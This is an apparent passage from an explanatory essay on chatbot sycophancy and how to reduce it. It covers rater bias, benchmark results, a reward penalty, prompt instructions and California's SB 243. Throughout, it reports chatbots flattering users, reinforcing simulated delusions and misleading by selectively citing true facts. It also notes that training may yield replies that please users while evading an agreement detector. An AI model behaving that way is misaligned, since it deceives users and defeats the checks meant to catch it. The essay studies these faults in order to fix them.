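Suppose the hospital sees both what the surgeon decides and whether he was right. If he operates on a patient who needed it, the hospital raises its estimate that he is good from 50% to 67%. If he sends that patient home, the estimate falls to zero, because a good surgeon would never make that mistake. If the patient didn't need an operation, the estimate stays at 50% whatever he decides. Operating therefore never looks worse and sometimes looks much better, so he operates on everyone and is right half the time.

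Now suppose the hospital learns only whether he was right. A success raises its estimate to 60% and a failure lowers it to 40%, so he follows his own judgement and is right five times out of eight. The hospital also learns something about his ability, which it couldn't when he always operated.

Revealing decisions is sometimes better than hiding them. If one decision is only slightly better evidence of ability than another, experts will follow their judgement anyway, and the hospital gains by seeing everything. In Prat's words, "the fear of failure" keeps experts from conforming. He concludes that governments should not reveal decisions before people can see the results, and notes that Sweden releases working papers only once a decision has taken effect.

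Outsiders can make the effects of this tuning more visible by publishing how often each chatbot misleads people. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes such a comparison by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London. Grok and Gemini encouraged the simulated user's delusions, while Claude and a newer version of ChatGPT tried to slow the conversation down. A user could hardly discover this alone, because someone with a delusion is unlikely to notice that a chatbot is reinforcing it.

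Publishing a chatbot's score lets customers and reporters punish a company for a fault that its users like. But it also gives the company a new target, and a poorly designed score can make advice worse. *Costly transparency* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2012) shows that observing results can do harm when some mistakes are much more serious than others. For example, because most headaches are harmless, a chatbot scored on how often it is right would do well by reassuring everybody who has one, including the few who urgently need a doctor. A published score should therefore weight each mistake by the damage it would do.

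### Keeping some decisions away from user votes

In Maskin and Tirole's model, judges have no reason to pander, but insulating officials from voters works less reliably in practice. American disaster relief followed television coverage even though the ambassadors who released it never faced voters.

The mildest way to insulate a chatbot from its users' approval is to collect preferences from different people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when users made contested moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 19.6 percentage points, compared with 3.3 points among Community Alignment's annotators. When users made unsupported claims about themselves, those annotators favoured the less agreeable reply by 7.7 points.

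Those annotators were ordinary people, so raters don't have to be experts to resist flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the instructions matter, since Chatbot Arena lets voters pick whichever reply they like, while Community Alignment draws more attention to people's values. Whatever the cause, a company can cheaply check before training whether its ratings favor agreement when the user is wrong.

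A company can also write down how the chatbot should behave and train it to comply. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as supporting this approach, since explicit rules need not reflect raters' biases. The rules have to be chosen carefully, because criteria that favor supportiveness can also reward sycophancy. They also have to override conflicting user feedback, which OpenAI's rule against sycophancy failed to do in April 2025.

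### Tests that can stop a launch

In response, OpenAI promised that behaviour problems could block a launch, as safety problems already could. Until then, it had mostly used its tests for faults such as deception to track progress. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and act on staff judgement even where it had no good measurement. That policy would have covered the April testers' unease. OpenAI also planned an early trial for users who wanted to give feedback, and said it would explain the known limitations of even small updates.

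OpenAI now measures sycophancy, as its figures for GPT-5 show. Outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether a bad score has ever stopped a launch, because companies have little reason to announce versions they never released. If companies published the pass mark in advance, outsiders could more easily check a promise to hold back models that fail.

A blocking test also has to resemble the conversations in which chatbots fail. In *SPINE* (2026), a language model plays a user who sincerely believes something false and keeps insisting on it. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in within five turns in 50% of conversations and within 25 turns in 92%. A company that stopped the test after five turns would miss nearly half of these failures.

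One test can't cover every kind of flattery. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) cites a finding by Ye and colleagues that training a model out of one form doesn't stop it from showing others. A chatbot could learn to correct users who get the capital of France wrong, for example, and still side with every user who describes a quarrel with a sister.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models users who weigh evidence perfectly but talk to a chatbot that favours whatever they already suspect. The researchers simulated two remedies, limiting the chatbot to true statements and warning users that it flatters. The Decoder reports that both greatly reduced the number of users who became convinced of something false, but neither brought it to zero. A chatbot limited to true statements can still mislead by choosing which ones to mention. If someone suspects that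 a food additive is making him ill, it can describe the two studies that found harm and leave out the twenty that didn't.

### A penalty for agreeing with mistakes

A test detects sycophancy after training. Shapira and colleagues derived a change to the reward that should stop training from adding any:

corrected reward = reward − λ, if the user is mistaken and the reply agrees

The penalty λ depends on the same two averages that determine whether training increases agreement:

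λ = β × ln(E[e^(r/β) | the reply agrees] / E[e^(r/β) | the reply corrects])

If this is negative, λ is zero because training would already make agreement rarer. As before, r is the reward and a smaller β means stronger training.

In the Great Wall example, agreeing earned 0.2 more than correcting, and β was 0.1. The ratio of the averages is e², so λ is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which cancels the raters' preference. The chatbot therefore still agrees 40% of the time after training, rather than rising to 83%.

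The exponential averages matter when a few replies earn unusually high rewards. In the earlier example, where 1% of agreeing replies earned a reward of 1, the formula gives a λ of about 0.54, which is enough to stop agreement from rising to 99%.

Shapira and colleagues proved that, among all chatbots that agree with mistaken users no more than the starting model did, this correction produces the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. The chatbot therefore keeps as much as possible of what it learned from the ratings about clarity, tone and usefulness, but it also keeps the flattery it started with. Doubling the penalty in the Great Wall example would cut agreement to about 8%, but it would also move the chatbot further from what raters liked.

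The correction remains theoretical because the team didn't train a chatbot with it. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a score for agreement reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose the best of several replies.

In practice, a developer would probably use the same penalty for all prompts, and would need software to detect agreement. Agreement is difficult to detect because a reply can endorse a view by leaving things out. Training would also tend to produce wordings that please the user without triggering the detector.

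The developer must also know when the user is mistaken. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a correct statement 95% of the time, but the software wrongly marks the statement as false. With β at 0.1, a penalty of 0.2 would cut agreement to 72%, so the chatbot would dispute the true statement in more than a quarter of its replies.

### Telling a chatbot not to agree

The easiest remedy to apply is an instruction. Lee reports a Georgia Tech study, publicised in October 2026, in which telling chatbots not to simply agree cut the number of replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%. That is a large reduction for one sentence of text, but the conversations were simulated.

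Other tests have been less encouraging. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) added an instruction against sycophancy to questions in which the user stated a mistaken belief. Qwen's share of correct answers rose by up to 7.2 percentage points, but the instruction didn't improve DeepSeek or Doubao.

Timing may also matter. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, had chatbots talk with a simulated deluded user and told them at the fourth turn to be honest. The chatbots pushed back, but returned to affirming the delusion within a few turns once the user resumed. They correctly criticised the same claims when shown them outside the conversation, so they weren't agreeing out of ignorance.

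Luthra suspects that a model's own earlier agreeable replies influence it more than a brief correction does. He hasn't tested this, and he ran most of his experiments on one model, Claude Haiku 5.5. If he is right, developers would do better to give the instruction at the start, or to have a second model assess the user's claims without seeing the conversation.

### Laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to software if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, companies must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, companies must also report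 each year on how they handle suicidal users.

The law does little to stop companies from training chatbots for engagement. An early version of the bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement. The remaining provisions mostly cover disclosure and crises. A reminder after three hours won't affect a tactic that delays a user's goodbye by a minute. Labels probably won't stop flattery either, judging by the experiments of Cheng and colleagues.

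A law that regulated tuning directly would be harder to write. A ban on rewarding longer conversations could also apply to a language tutor whose pupils stay because they are learning. Requiring companies to disclose which user signals they train on, and how heavily they weight each one, would be easier to enforce and would let outsiders look for harm.

### What the remedies cost

A less flattering chatbot may lose users, since flattery made participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments more eager to return. The best evidence that the loss would be small comes from Liang and colleagues' study, where shoppers liked the honest chatbot almost as much at first and far more once they knew the result. That should reassure a company that sells shopping advice or programming help, but it is less reassuring for advice about quarrels, because a user who never hears the other side may never discover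 that the flattering chatbot was wrong. If only one company makes its chatbot less flattering, it could lose those users to a rival, which is an argument for rules that bind every company.

Some users will also miss a warmer model, as many did when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. But a company can remove unjustified endorsement and keep the warmth. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a friendly tone did not weaken the effect of criticism. Anderson and colleagues note that users complain both when a chatbot is too affirming and when it turns cold. They attribute both complaints to chatbots using one manner for every purpose, and suggest letting people choose whether the chatbot should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them.

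A company that rewards chatbots for disagreeing will also get disagreement when users are right. The remedy is to count needless contradiction as an error, along with undue agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do this by treating a strong challenge to a valid claim as a separate fault. If a test includes both users who are right and users who are wrong, a chatbot gains no advantage by arguing with everyone.

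The charge of paternalism is harder to answer. Adults have told the company what they like, and the company proposes to give them something else for their own good. It may misjudge what is good for them, or promote its own values while claiming to serve their welfare. Users have even less say over the staff who write a chatbot's rules than voters have over judges, whom they can't remove for having bad aims.

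Companies can't avoid choosing which of a user's wishes matters, and they make that choice even when they count a thumbs up given within seconds and not an opinion given a month later. The shoppers who rated the misleading chatbot 3.74 gave it 2.65 once they knew what they had bought. Training on the second rating defers to their own judgement after they have learned more. This argument applies only where people do learn more, and it doesn't justify overriding them on questions of taste or faith.

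Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer an optional mode designed for long-term well-being. The chatbot would have to give its reasons for disagreeing, and the user could overrule it. This answers most of the objection, since nobody has to accept the advice or even receive it. But the people who most enjoy flattery are probably the least likely to choose this mode, so the company's choice of default would still matter a great deal.

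The objection is also weaker when other people are harmed. A woman may knowingly prefer a chatbot that always takes her side, but the sister who never gets an apology had no say in that choice. Anderson and colleagues would therefore limit harm to others as well as measure what is good for the user.
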